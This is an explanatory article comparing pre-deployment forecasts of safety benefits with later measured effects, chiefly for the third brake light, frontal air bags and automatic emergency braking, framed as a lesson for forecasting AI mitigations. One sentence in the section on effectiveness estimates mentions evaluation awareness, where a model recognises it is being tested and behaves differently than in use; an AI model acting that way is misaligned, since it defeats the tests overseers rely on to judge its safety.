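# How accurate forecasts of safety benefits are before deployment: vehicle safety technologies and AI mitigations

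## How safety benefits are forecast and later measured

A safety-benefit forecast is an estimate, made before a safety measure comes into general use, of how much harm it will prevent. Regulators use these forecasts to decide whether to require a device, and manufacturers use them to choose what to build. AI developers now make similar forecasts about AI mitigations, which are changes to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to reduce a specified harm. Traffic researchers call a forecast a prospective estimate. Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019), in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, distinguish it from a retrospective estimate, which comes from data on vehicles already in ordinary use. The retrospective estimate is also called the realized effect.

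Vehicle safety is one of the few fields in which researchers have checked many forecasts against extensive later data. Much of that record comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Regulatory Analysis*, the agency has estimated the costs and benefits of its future rules since 1970. The documents containing these estimates for proposed and final rules have had several names, including regulatory impact analysis. The list in NHTSA's *Regulatory Analyses, Regulatory Evaluations, and Other Reports* starts with a study of occupant protection from April 1971 and runs to July 2018.

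In 1975 NHTSA also drew up a plan to evaluate standards already in force, and in September 1979 it published the first report, on the strength of side doors. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, counts 82 such evaluations by June 2014. NHTSA's *Evaluation Program Plan Calendar Years 2004-2007* (2004) explains that the agency began before presidential orders and a 1993 statute required all federal agencies to review their existing rules, and that it had large crash databases to work with. One database covers every fatal crash in the United States since 1975. Even so, an evaluation typically takes a year or two, and a study that follows a changing technology can take five years or more.

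A further advantage, according to Aiken and Brumbaugh (2023) in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, is that NHTSA uses the same crash data for its forecasts and many of its later evaluations. The historical record also limits the benefit a forecaster can plausibly claim, since a device can't prevent more crashes than would otherwise occur. New hazards have no such record. When the US aviation regulator expanded the permitted uses of small drones, its analysts had no accident history to start from and did not formally consider the effects on safety.

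### The benefit formula

NHTSA's basic calculation, as Aiken and Brumbaugh give it, multiplies a target population by an effectiveness rate and by a money value. The target population is the set of crashes, injuries or other harmful events that the measure could in principle prevent or lessen. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the measure reduces a stated outcome in a stated population. Without the money value, the product is a number of crashes, injuries or deaths. To forecast that number for a particular year, an analyst must also allow for vehicles that lack the device, for devices that fail or that drivers switch off, and for changes in how people drive:

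benefit = target population × effectiveness × share of vehicles equipped × share of occasions on which the device works and is used − harm added by offsetting behaviour

An invented example shows how much depends on the first term. Suppose a country has 100,000 crashes a year. In 20,000 of them, the front of one car hits the back of another, and in half of these, or 10,000, the speed and visibility are within the range a new automatic brake can handle. When it is on and working, the brake prevents 80% of the crashes within its range and none outside it. A quarter of cars have the brake, and it is on and working 80% of the time.

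| Target population | Crashes a year | Effectiveness | Share equipped × share in use | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear crashes within the brake's range | 10,000 | 80% | 0.25 × 0.80 | 1,600 |
| All front-to-rear crashes | 20,000 | 40% | 0.25 × 0.80 | 1,600 |
| All crashes | 100,000 | 8% | 0.25 × 0.80 | 1,600 |

A manufacturer and a sceptic could truthfully describe the same number of prevented crashes as 80% and 8%, because the percentages are shares of different totals. If drivers who have the brake follow the car ahead more closely and cause 200 extra crashes, the net benefit falls from 1,600 prevented crashes to 1,400.

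Published forecasts vary in the same way. Kovaceva and colleagues assessed prototype systems that brake, and in some situations steer, to avoid cyclists and pedestrians. They estimated that the braking function could prevent 61% to 71% of cyclist deaths in collisions with a car if every car in the European Union had it and it always worked. They then assumed that 20% of cars would have the system and that 82% of those drivers would leave it on, which reduced the estimate to 10–12% of those deaths. Only about half of the cyclists killed in Europe die in a crash between one car and one bicycle, so this is 5–6% of all cyclist deaths. The 20% was an illustration, and the actual share depends heavily on the year. Air bags took ten years to reach 20% of cars and fifteen to reach half.

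A safety technology's effectiveness tends to be more stable than the number of lives it saves. Kahane reports that follow-up studies found quite stable effectiveness percentages for seat belts, frontal air bags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. His estimate of the lives saved each year by all vehicle safety technologies fell from 30,312 in 2007 to 26,098 in 2011, even though the share of potential deaths they prevented rose from 51% to 55%. Americans were driving less, especially in high-risk conditions, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. A forecast based on exactly the right effectiveness could therefore still have missed the number of lives saved by thousands.

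### Where an effectiveness figure comes from

Effectiveness is typically the hardest term to estimate, and forecasters have several ways to do it. One is to run the actual hardware on a test track under controlled conditions. Kovaceva and colleagues value the realism of these tests but note that their expense keeps the number small, and that the system is tested against dummies without an ordinary driver.

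Counterfactual simulation is a cheaper method, in which analysts reconstruct recorded crashes in a computer model and replay them with the safety system added. They can run thousands of cases early in development, but the accuracy of the results depends on how well they model the sensors, the brakes and the people. In the cyclist study, one simulated version of the brake avoided 53 of 143 recorded crashes (37%) in which a car turned right across the path of a cyclist travelling the same way. On the track, the prototype avoided all six collisions, at speeds of 10 and 15 km/h. Real crashes include higher speeds and worse sightlines, so the track result is weak evidence of how the brake would perform in them.

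Kovaceva and colleagues combined simulation and track-test results by counting each track test as two simulated crashes. In simulations of a car turning left at 15 km/h and meeting a cyclist from the left, 20 collisions were avoided and 11 were not. Adding one successful track test raised the number avoided to 22 and the estimated chance of avoidance from about 65% to about 67%. The researchers chose the double weight themselves and tried other values to see how much it mattered.

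In laboratory tests of devices that protect people during a crash, researchers crash vehicles with dummies inside and use the results to estimate human injuries. They also put volunteers in driving simulators that model the safety system. Volunteers who know they are being watched may drive differently, as Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) cautions about a study of truck drivers with observers on board. AI developers face a related problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. This can make it behave differently in the test than in use.

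Regulators turn to expert judgment when no one can run an experiment. Aiken and Brumbaugh describe how the Federal Aviation Administration forecast the benefit of requiring airlines to adopt formal safety management systems. Its reviewers read reports on 123 accidents involving human error and assigned each a probability that such a system would have averted it. For most accidents they chose 20%, without a statistical analysis to support that figure. The agency also cited a 2009 airliner crash near Buffalo in support of four separate rules, and estimated their probabilities of preventing it at 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. It keeps the probabilities for a single crash from adding up to more than 1, which prevents double counting but does not show that any of the estimates is right.

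A fleet trial comes closer to ordinary use. Some vehicles in working fleets, such as taxis or company cars, get the device and comparable ones do not, as in trials of the third brake light. If the experimenters randomly choose which vehicles get the device, careful drivers cannot opt into the equipped group.

Once some manufacturers sell a device voluntarily, analysts can also compare the crash records of vehicles with and without it before any rule takes effect. The records cover real crashes, but the buyers chose the device. Selective recruitment is the tendency of early adopters to be at lower risk than people who adopt a measure later or never. Cautious early buyers would have crashed less even without the device, so a naive comparison overstates its benefit. Buyers can also be riskier drivers than non-buyers. German insurers found higher crash rates in cars with antilock brakes, and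 Science Serving Society mentions riskier buyers as a possible reason.

### Measuring the realized effect

NHTSA's evaluators usually begin by comparing vehicles of the same model built just before and just after it gained the device, for instance two model years on each side. The older vehicles already have every earlier safety improvement, so the comparison separates the new device's effect from theirs. Owners may still drive the newer cars more miles, on different roads or at different hours, and no crash database records how far each car travelled.

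Control-group crashes deal with this. They are crashes that the device should not affect, and their number serves as a measure of how much, and in what traffic, each group of vehicles drives. For automatic braking, the affected crashes are those in which a car strikes the one ahead, and the control crashes are those in which another vehicle strikes the car from behind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars without the brake have 1,000 striking crashes and 1,000 struck ones, while cars with it have 1,020 striking crashes and 2,000 struck ones. The raw count of striking crashes is slightly higher with the brake. But the cars with the brake were evidently in traffic about twice as much, and the ratio of striking to struck crashes is 0.51 for them against 1.00 for the others:

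effectiveness = 1 − (1,020 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 1,000) = 49%

A large recent study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) follows this design. PARTS, which the non-profit MITRE runs, pools data from car makers and NHTSA. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles in crashes. A statistical model adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and other factors. Automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear striking crashes by 49.1%.

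The 49.1% figure is far better than any forecast made from six runs on a track, but it is still an estimate. PARTS knew whether the factory had fitted the automatic brake, but not whether it was switched on when the car crashed. The figure therefore already includes drivers who had switched the system off, and multiplying it by the share of drivers who leave the system on would deduct them twice. Newer cars also tend to crash less for reasons unrelated to the brake. By the 2020 model year, so few new cars lacked the brake that the researchers had trouble separating its effect from that of newness and had to add a special adjustment.

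The control crashes can also bias the estimate. Science Serving Society reports a 1989 finding by Kahane that, among cars in crashes, a seven-year-old car was about 30% less likely than a new one to have been struck from behind. If the devices are mostly on new cars, a larger share of those cars' crashes will be control crashes whatever the device does, and a study that ignored age would overstate the benefit. This is one reason PARTS adjusted for model year.

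Two estimates from the same partnership in the same year differ slightly, which shows some of the remaining uncertainty. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* put effectiveness at 46% for the 2015–2017 model years and 52% for 2021–2023. The PARTS report on injury crashes gives a rise from 44% to 53% between older and newer generations of the technology. Both show improvement, but a forecast's measured accuracy would depend slightly on which pair of figures it was compared with.

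Counting lives saved requires a further inference, because nobody can identify the people who would have died. Kahane reasons that if belts are 50% effective and 100 belted people died, belts must have saved another 100, and he calls this "a leap of faith". The count also depends on the method. Kahane credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. NHTSA estimates how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt and cars were otherwise unchanged. Kahane instead imagines removing every safety device, starting with the newest.

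His example of drivers in head-on crashes illustrates the gap. It starts with 381 deaths in cars with air bags and belts. Without air bags there would be 510 deaths, and without belts as well there would be 879, so belts are estimated to save 369 lives. Applying the same 42% belt effectiveness directly to the 381 deaths would give only about 276 lives saved. Both calculations are valid, but a forecast made on one basis needs to be checked on the same basis.

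### Risk compensation and the forecast ratio

Risk compensation means that people take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected, which offsets some or all of the benefit. Science Serving Society describes an experiment in which drivers decided whether to cross in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters gave them a car with stronger acceleration, which added half a second of safety margin, the drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about three quarters of the extra margin.

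The same work proposes a simple equation for such responses:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change in safety

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody altered their behaviour. The prediction holds when *f* is 0, the benefit disappears when *f* is −1, and the measure does harm when *f* is below −1. Values above 0 mean that people became more careful. Science Serving Society sorted 24 comparisons by this scheme and found examples in every range, although the data were mostly too rough to give *f* an exact value. It rejects the term "risk compensation" for that reason and because the phrase names a cause before anyone has established one. The objection is fair, but the term is standard and does no harm as long as researchers test for the behaviour rather than infer it from a disappointing result.

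The forecast ratio covers errors of every kind. It is the realized effect divided by the forecast effect, for the same outcome and population. If a regulator forecasts a 40% reduction in a type of crash and evaluators later find 30%, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right. When a change in behaviour is the only thing the forecaster missed, the ratio equals 1 + *f*. A ratio below 1 is not in itself evidence of risk compensation, because there are usually other possible explanations, such as hardware that works less well in rain or a test group of unusually careful drivers.

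The ratio of measured to forecast benefit is misleading when the two figures cover different outcomes. In the PARTS data, automatic braking reduced all front-to-rear striking crashes by 49.1% and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. A forecast of a 50% reduction in all such crashes would have a ratio of 0.98. If someone mistakenly used the injury figure, the ratio would be 1.11 and the forecast would look too cautious.

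Differences in which vehicles are counted can distort the result much more. Kahane estimates that electronic stability control saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when about a fifth of the cars and light trucks on American roads had it. Dividing that count by a forecast for a fully equipped fleet would give a ratio far below 1 even if the forecast were exact. For a fair comparison, the analyst has to either scale the forecast down to the vehicles that had the system in 2012 or compare the percentage reductions in the same type of crash instead.

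## The third brake light in fleet trials and on the road

Since September 1985, every new passenger car sold in the United States has had a third brake light, a small red lamp on the car's centre line, mounted higher than the other two. NHTSA calls it the center high-mounted stop lamp. It comes on only when the driver brakes and is meant to make the driver behind react sooner. In NHTSA's tests, following drivers reacted 0.11 seconds faster, in which time a car at 55 mph travels nearly three metres.

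NHTSA had unusually strong evidence before it required the lamp, because three fleet trials had given almost the same result. The evidence collected afterward is also good. In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, Kahane and Hertz (1998) tracked the lamp's effect through ten years of police reports and found that it reduced rear impacts by 4.3% in the long run, about an eighth of what NHTSA had forecast.

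### Three trials and a forecast

The first trial used 2,100 taxis in the Washington area and compared four lighting systems, which TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989) describes. The control cabs had only the standard lights, and a second group had the standard lights plus the single high lamp. A third group had a pair of high lamps for braking and turning, and a fourth had low lamps that separated the running lights from the brake and turn signals. Drivers reported every crash and said whether they had been braking when the other vehicle hit them. Cabs with the single high lamp had 54% fewer rear impacts while braking, per million miles, than the control cabs.

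NHTSA then repeated the test with drivers who were more like the general public. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier, 1981) reports a trial of 5,400 telephone-company cars, split equally between test and control groups. The cars covered 55 million miles in 12 months, and those with the lamp had 53% fewer rear impacts while braking.

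The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, ran the third trial, which used New York taxis. Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick (1981), in *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems*, found that cabs with a high lamp had about half as many rear-end collisions as those without one. Kahane (1989), in *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*, gives the average reduction as 51%. Kahane and Hertz put the range over all three trials at 48% to 54%.

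These percentages cover only crashes in which the struck car was braking. That was true of about 67% of the rear impacts in the trials, and in the rest the lamp was dark and could not have helped. The reduction in all rear impacts is therefore about two thirds as large:

reduction in all rear impacts = 0.67 × reduction in rear impacts while braking

This conversion gives reductions of 36%, 35% and 34% in all rear impacts for the three trials. In its October 1983 regulatory impact analysis, NHTSA rounded the trial results down to a 50% reduction in rear impacts while braking, or 33% in all rear impacts. The conversion looks sound, because in later Florida crash data the struck car was stopped, slowing or turning in 73% of non-fatal rear impacts, close to the share in the trials.

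### The effect in ordinary traffic

The first evaluation came quickly. Kahane (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, used police reports from 50 areas in the summer of 1986 and compared 1986 cars, which all had the lamp, with 1985 cars, most of which did not. Frontal and side crashes served as the control group. The 1985 cars had 1,860 rear impacts and 5,602 control crashes, and the 1986 cars had 1,571 and 5,469:

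1 − (1,571 ÷ 5,469) ÷ (1,860 ÷ 5,602) = 13.5%

About a tenth of the 1985 cars also had the lamp, usually because the owner had added one from a kit. Correcting for these cars raised the estimate to 14.8%.

Two years later, Kahane used a full year of data from 11 states to estimate 11.3% for 1987. Kahane and Hertz later lowered this to 8.5% by correcting differently for the age of the cars. Older cars have proportionately fewer rear impacts, probably because many of them end up with more aggressive drivers or in places with less traffic. Ignoring age therefore makes the lamp look less effective than it is, unlike in the automatic-braking studies, because rear impacts are the crashes that the lamp should prevent. In Florida in 1987, the 1986 cars had 7% fewer rear impacts than the 1985 cars, relative to other crashes, but 20% more than the 1980 cars.

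Kahane's 1989 evaluation corrected for vehicle age by fitting a straight line. In Florida, the apparent benefit fell by about five percentage points for each extra year of age difference, and extending the line back to a difference of zero gave an estimated effect of about 14%. But the age effect is not linear. Rear impacts made up 23.4% of the crashes of brand-new Florida cars and 23.3% of those of three-year-old cars, and the share began to fall steadily only after that. The straight line therefore overcorrected for the nearly new cars on either side of the changeover and overstated the benefit. Kahane and Hertz fitted a curve instead.

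| Period | Evidence | Reduction in all rear impacts | 95% range | Forecast ratio (against 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1986 | Kahane's 1987 evaluation | 14.8% | at least 7–22% | 0.45 |
| 1987 | Kahane's 1989 evaluation | 11.3% | 8.8–13.8% | 0.34 |
| 1986 | Kahane and Hertz | 5.1% | 2.5–7.7% | 0.15 |
| 1987 | Kahane and Hertz | 8.5% | 6.1–10.9% | 0.26 |
| 1988 | Kahane and Hertz | 7.2% | 4.8–9.5% | 0.22 |
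| 1989–1995 | Kahane and Hertz | 4.3% | 2.9–5.8% | 0.13 |

The long-run forecast ratio is 4.3 ÷ 33, or about 0.13, with a range of 0.09 to 0.18 based on the statistical uncertainty in the 4.3%. An independent study, *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996), supports the low figure. It compared insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 for 1985 and 1986 cars and found 5% fewer rear-end collisions than expected without the lamp.

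### Why the trials promised so much more

Chance probably contributed to the trials' high estimates. The 1986 evaluation included 1,571 rear-damaged cars with the lamp, which Kahane and Hertz describe as 15 times the sample in the field tests. That implies the trials had only about a hundred struck vehicles with the lamp. If the control vehicles covered the same distance, a rough calculation puts the 95% range around a 35% reduction at about 17% to 49%. The trials could easily have overstated the effect by half, but a true effect of 4.3% is far outside the range. The three trials agreed closely partly by luck, since estimates from so few crashes would normally be further apart.

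An earlier trial makes it even less plausible that chance was the whole explanation. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) reports on San Francisco taxis with an amber light, mounted in the centre of the rear, that signalled how hard the cab was slowing. Their rear-end collision rate was 60.6% lower than that of control cabs, so a different lamp in a similar place had an equally large effect. The Washington results count against one possible explanation, that drivers were simply reacting to any unfamiliar light. NHTSA told a correspondent in the early 1980s that the pair of high lamps, which was just as unfamiliar, had been "not nearly as effective" as the single one.

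Differences in reporting could also explain the gap between the trials and the police data. Drivers in the trials reported every impact, even those that caused no damage, while police reports usually start at several hundred dollars of damage. If the lamp mainly prevented gentle bumps, the trials would show a large benefit and the police files a small one. The police data provide little support for this explanation. In 1989–1995 the lamp reduced crashes with only property damage by 4.3% and injury crashes by 4.0%. It reduced crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away by 4.7% and other crashes by 3.0%, so the effect was, if anything, larger in the more damaging crashes. The effect disappeared only in fatal crashes, in which the striking vehicle was often travelling at 55 mph or more. However, the police files omit bumps too slight to be reported to the police, and the trials may have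 included many of them. Drivers in the trials could also see whether their own vehicle had the lamp, and nobody can now check whether that affected what they reported.

The best-known explanation is that the novelty wore off. In the trials, the drivers behind the equipped vehicles were ordinary members of the public who had hardly ever seen the lamp. It would have stayed unusual to them however long the trials lasted, because only a few thousand vehicles had it. By 1987 about a quarter of American cars had the lamp, and by 1995 most did. NHTSA warned in its evaluation plan, published with the rule in 1983, that effectiveness might change as the lamp spread.

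The later data fit this account. The effect fell by half between 1987 and 1989 and then showed no statistically significant decline, although a slow one of about a quarter of a percentage point a year remains possible. In the 1987 data, the lamp reduced pile-ups of three or more vehicles (by 14.6%) more than two-vehicle collisions (by 9.8%), apparently because drivers could see it through the windows of the car in front. In the 1989–1995 data, it reduced pile-ups by 2.5% and two-vehicle collisions by 5.5%. Kahane and Hertz suggest that a lamp two cars ahead is easier to ignore once it is familiar. They also mention that taller vehicles and tinted glass were blocking more drivers' view, which is unrelated to novelty.

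Light trucks got the lamp between 1991 and 1994, when drivers already knew it from cars. If the lamp's effect depends on how familiar drivers are with it, the effect in trucks should have started at the low long-run level. The 1994–1996 estimate of 5.0% is consistent with this, but its range of 0.3% to 9.4% also includes the 8.5% seen in cars in 1987.

The 1986 estimate is harder to reconcile with fading novelty. The lamp was rarer that year than in 1987, so its effect should have been larger, but Kahane and Hertz found an effect of 5.1% in 1986 and 8.5% in 1987. The rise is statistically significant in one of their tests, though it falls just short of significance with the wider margins of error they prefer for their final results, so it may be noise. Even the top of the 1986 range, 7.7%, is far below the 35% in the trials. If novelty produced most of that 35%, its effect had already disappeared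 when only a small minority of cars had the lamp.

The data can isolate only the last part of the decline, from 8.5% in 1987 to 4.3% in the long run. Kahane and Hertz used the same eight states and the same method from 1987 onwards, so a change in record-keeping is an unlikely reason for this fall. The most natural explanation is that drivers paid less attention to the lamp over time, but crash counts would look the same if drivers had come to rely on it and followed more closely. This fall accounts for only 4.2 of the 28.7 percentage points between the forecast and the long-run effect. The other 24.5 were already missing by 1987. The vehicles, the reporting, the sample size and the number of lamps on the road all changed between the trials and that year, and the surviving data cannot show how much each change contributed to the shortfall.

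### How the totals came out nearly right

In its 1983 analysis, NHTSA also forecast that the lamp would prevent 40,000 injuries and $434 million in property damage a year. Kahane and Hertz later estimated 58,000 to 70,000 injuries and $655 million. They calculated these totals by multiplying the lamp's measured effectiveness by national crash figures for 1994, assuming that every car and light truck had the lamp.

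The comparison is fairer after adjusting for inflation and light trucks. NHTSA stated the forecast cost of the lamp in 1982 dollars, while the 1998 figures are in 1994 dollars. If the damage forecast is also in 1982 dollars, the price factor of about 1.53 that Kahane and Hertz applied to the lamp's cost raises that forecast from $434 million to $666 million. The forecast also covered only cars. Americans bought about 10 million cars a year in the late 1980s and about 15 million cars and light trucks a year in the mid-1990s, so a third is a reasonable guess at the trucks' share. Removing that share from the 1998 figures leaves about $437 million in damage and 39,000 to 47,000 injuries. The forecast ratio is then roughly 0.66 for damage and close to 1 for injuries, both far better than the 0.13 for effectiveness.

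The damage forecast was roughly accurate because NHTSA's cautious assumptions offset most of its overestimate of the lamp's effectiveness. NHTSA assumed that the lamp would prevent no rural crashes, since the trials had mostly involved minor collisions in towns. TR News reports about 3.5 million crashes a year in 1979 and 1980 in which a vehicle struck the rear of a passenger vehicle, 77% of them urban. A 33% reduction in urban crashes would prevent about 890,000 a year, close to the 900,000 that TR News gives as NHTSA's forecast. NHTSA also valued the damage at only $282 per vehicle. The table shows each term of the calculation separately, and its 1998 column includes light trucks.

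| Term | 1983 forecast | 1998 estimate | 1998 ÷ 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the lamp might prevent, per year | 2.7 million (urban only) | 4.5–5.5 million | 1.7–2.0 |
| Effectiveness | 33% | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| Crashes prevented | 900,000 | 194,000–239,000 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Damage per prevented crash, 1994 dollars | $740 | $2,700–3,400 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Total damage prevented, 1994 dollars | $666 million | $655 million | 0.98 |

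NHTSA expected the lamp to prevent about four times as many crashes as the later estimate, and valued each prevented crash at about a quarter as much. The values differ partly because the 1998 figure includes costs associated with the damage, while TR News describes the forecast as covering car repairs alone. The size of the caution in valuing crashes was unrelated to the size of the error in predicting their number, so the near-perfect match in the last row is largely a coincidence.

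The injury forecast was close for a different reason, as NHTSA based it on reaction times instead of the 33%. It assumed a range of speeds for crashes with injuries and worked out how a quicker reaction by the following driver would change them. According to Kahane's 1989 evaluation, about 694,000 people a year were injured in crashes with a rear-struck car in 1983–1985, just before the rule. Preventing 40,000 of those injuries would have reduced them by about 6%, compared with the 4.0% reduction that Kahane and Hertz later measured for injury crashes. This estimate was therefore much closer than the one from the fleet trials.

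The later totals are sensitive to the choice of target population. In 1989 Kahane estimated that the lamp would prevent 126,000 police-reported crashes a year once all cars had it. In 1998 Kahane and Hertz put its effectiveness at 4.3%, down from 11.3%, but still estimated that it would prevent 92,000 to 137,000 crashes a year. They had added light trucks, broadened the definition of a rear impact and, for the higher figure, used a much larger estimate of the number of police-reported crashes. The 1983 forecast of damage prevented would have looked far too low against the 1989 estimate, which was $910 million a year in 1987 dollars for cars alone.

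NHTSA underestimated the lamp's cost. It expected the lamp to add between $6.34 and $10.37 to the cost of a car, in 1994 dollars, but the actual lifetime cost was $13.60, including fuel and replacement bulbs. According to NHTSA's 1998 press release, each dollar spent on the lamp still saved $3.18 in property damage. At that rate, the lamp would pay for itself if it were only about 1.4% effective, which is less than half the low end of the measured range. The lamp was so cheap that requiring it was still justified, even though the forecast of its effectiveness, the most important number in the decision, was off by a factor of eight.

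## Frontal air bags and the 1984 forecast of lives saved

In July 1984, nine months after its forecast for the third brake light, NHTSA published a forecast for frontal air bags, which inflate from the steering wheel and dashboard. This forecast was more consequential and was based on much less road data. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated that air bags alone, without seat belts, would reduce deaths among people in the front seats of cars by 20% to 40%. It estimated that air bags in every car would save 4,410 to 8,960 lives a year if seat belt use stayed the same. By the late 1990s the official estimate was about 3,000 lives a year, below the 1984 range.

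In 1970 NHTSA issued its first rule on automatic protection, which works without any action by the occupant. It issued another in 1977 and cancelled it in 1981, but in 1983 the Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary. The 1984 rule let manufacturers choose between air bags and belts that fasten themselves. According to the Mercatus Center (1998), a research institute at George Mason University, buyers disliked the automatic belts and manufacturers turned to air bags within a few years. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to require air bags in all passenger vehicles by September 1998.

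### The calculation

NHTSA projected 24,560 front-seat deaths in cars in 1990 and assumed that belt use would stay at its 1983 level of 12.5%. It also assumed that 2% of driving would take place without a working air bag, mainly because some owners would remove the bag or fail to replace it after a crash. The results are for a fleet in which every car has bags for all the front seats:

| Scenario | Low | Midpoint | High |
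|---|---|---|---|
| Air bags, nobody wears a belt | 3,780 | 6,190 | 8,630 |
| Air bags, 12.5% wear a lap belt | 4,410 | 6,670 | 8,960 |
| Air bags, 12.5% wear a lap and shoulder belt | 4,570 | 6,830 | 9,110 |

The figures count lives saved beyond those that belts were already saving. The top row is the case in which people with air bags stop wearing belts altogether, so NHTSA subtracted the lives that belts would have saved, about 1,460 at the midpoint. The subtraction made little difference because so few people wore belts. Nearly all of the spread between the low and high figures comes from the 20–40% range for effectiveness.

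### Where the 20–40% came from

About 12,000 cars with air bags had been on American roads, most of them large General Motors cars from the 1974 to 1976 model years. NHTSA knew of ten front-seat deaths in the GM cars over 84,008 car-years. That is 0.119 deaths per thousand car-years, the same rate as in similar cars without air bags, so the measured effectiveness was zero. The 90% range was −70% to +46%. A difference of two deaths would have moved the estimate by 20 percentage points in either direction.

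Earlier estimates from the same cars had been much higher. NHTSA calculated 41% in 1979, when it knew of five deaths, and 54% in 1980, when it knew of six and used a different comparison group. A later search of vehicle identification numbers found that there had been seven deaths by the end of 1978. In 1984 NHTSA used the road data only as a reason not to go far above 40%. This was reasonable, because the data were sparse and injuries in the same cars suggested a benefit. But the data were still slightly informative. If bags prevented 40% of deaths, about six deaths would have been expected, and a rough calculation gives only about an 8% chance of ten or more.

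NHTSA relied instead on three new studies by its own analysts. All three used the National Crash Severity Study, a set of detailed investigations from 1977 to 1979 that included 924 deaths. None of the people who died had an air bag, so the analysts had to judge what a bag would have done.

Partyka narrowed the deaths down step by step. Among front-seat deaths, 84% involved a horizontal impact. In 73% of those, the car lost at least 12 mph of forward speed, and in 92% of the remainder the victim stayed in the car or went through the windscreen. She judged that a bag could have saved about 46% of the people left:

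0.84 × 0.73 × 0.92 × 0.46 = 26%

The estimate ranged from 22.5% to 27.8%, depending on how the doubtful cases were treated. Some of her colleagues wanted a figure slightly above 30%. Others objected that the method assumed air bags would save everyone in the crashes where they were supposed to work, which even the most promising safety devices had never done.

Kahane reviewed the deaths of 781 unbelted front-seat occupants and judged that an air bag would probably have saved 192 of them, or 25%. He tested the method by using it to estimate the share that lap and shoulder belts would have saved. The result was 51%, close to the 40–50% that NHTSA had derived from crashes involving people who wore them. This was a sensible check, but it did not guarantee that his judgments about air bags were right.

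Malliaris used a computer to lower the severity of each injury that a bag might have lessened, then recalculated each person's chance of dying. He estimated that bags would prevent 31.5% to 42% of deaths. The method required data on how abruptly the car had slowed, which investigators could establish more often in the frontal crashes where bags work best. The upper figure also included an estimate, based on relatively few cases, that bags would prevent 28% of deaths in crashes that caused catastrophic damage.

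The task force that combined this work was confident about the effect of air bags in frontal crashes at up to about 45 mph in which the passenger compartment stayed intact. It was unsure about their effect in side impacts, rollovers and catastrophic frontal crashes. It assumed that bags would do little in these crashes for the bottom of its range, and made more optimistic assumptions for the top.

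Outside estimates of effectiveness were mostly lower. Ford had calculated 27% in 1971 with a mathematical model of occupants' movements. In 1973 four General Motors engineers reviewed 706 deaths and estimated 18%. In 1979 Huelke and other crash investigators estimated 23% to 27% from 101 deaths, mostly in fast rural crashes. Renault told NHTSA that effectiveness could not exceed 20%, because bags offer little protection against repeated impacts and none to people thrown from the car. NHTSA replied that enough people died by striking whatever was directly in front of them to justify a higher figure.

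NHTSA's own earlier forecasts had also been high. In 1974 it estimated that air bags would be 32% effective and would save 9,000 lives a year beyond those that belts were saving. Road deaths then fell during the fuel crisis, which left fewer lives to save. By 1977 the agency had raised its effectiveness estimate to 40%, and it still forecast 9,000 lives saved a year. It had some grounds for the change, since belt use had fallen and new prototypes were performing well in the laboratory. But it is hard to have much confidence in the forecast, because the total stayed the same when the figures behind it changed.

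### The measured effect

By 1996 enough cars had air bags for NHTSA to measure their effect directly. It estimated that air bags reduced deaths among all drivers, belted and unbelted, by 11%. The agency later adopted separate figures of 14% for people without belts and 11% for people wearing them. The 20–40% forecast also applied to people without belts, so it should be compared with the 14% figure.

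| Estimate for unbelted occupants | Forecast reduction in deaths | Forecast ratio (14% ÷ forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1971 | 27% | 0.51 |
| General Motors, 1973 | 18% | 0.78 |
| NHTSA, 1974 | 32% | 0.44 |
| NHTSA, 1977 | 40% | 0.35 |
| Huelke and others, 1979 | 23–27% | 0.51–0.60 |
| Partyka, 1984 | 22.5–27.8% | 0.50–0.62 |
| Kahane, 1984 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Malliaris, 1984 | 31.5–42% | 0.33–0.44 |
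| NHTSA's final range, 1984 | 20–40% | 0.35–0.70 |

Every estimate was too high. If Kahane identified the right crashes, air bags saved only a little over half of the people he expected, which supports the objection to assuming complete success. General Motors came closest, but its engineers also estimated that lap and shoulder belts were 31% effective, well below the roughly 45% that later data support. They seem to have been pessimistic about restraints in general, which made their air-bag estimate more accurate than their method justified.

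The forecast for belted people was much more accurate. NHTSA estimated that lap and shoulder belts were 40–50% effective, and that belts and a bag together were 45–55% effective. At the midpoints, out of every 100 people who would die without any protection, 55 would die with a belt and 50 with both. The bag would prevent 5 of the 55 remaining deaths, or 9%. The measured figure was 11%, for a forecast ratio of 1.2. But NHTSA expected seven out of eight people to be unbelted, so most of the total error came from the forecast for that group.

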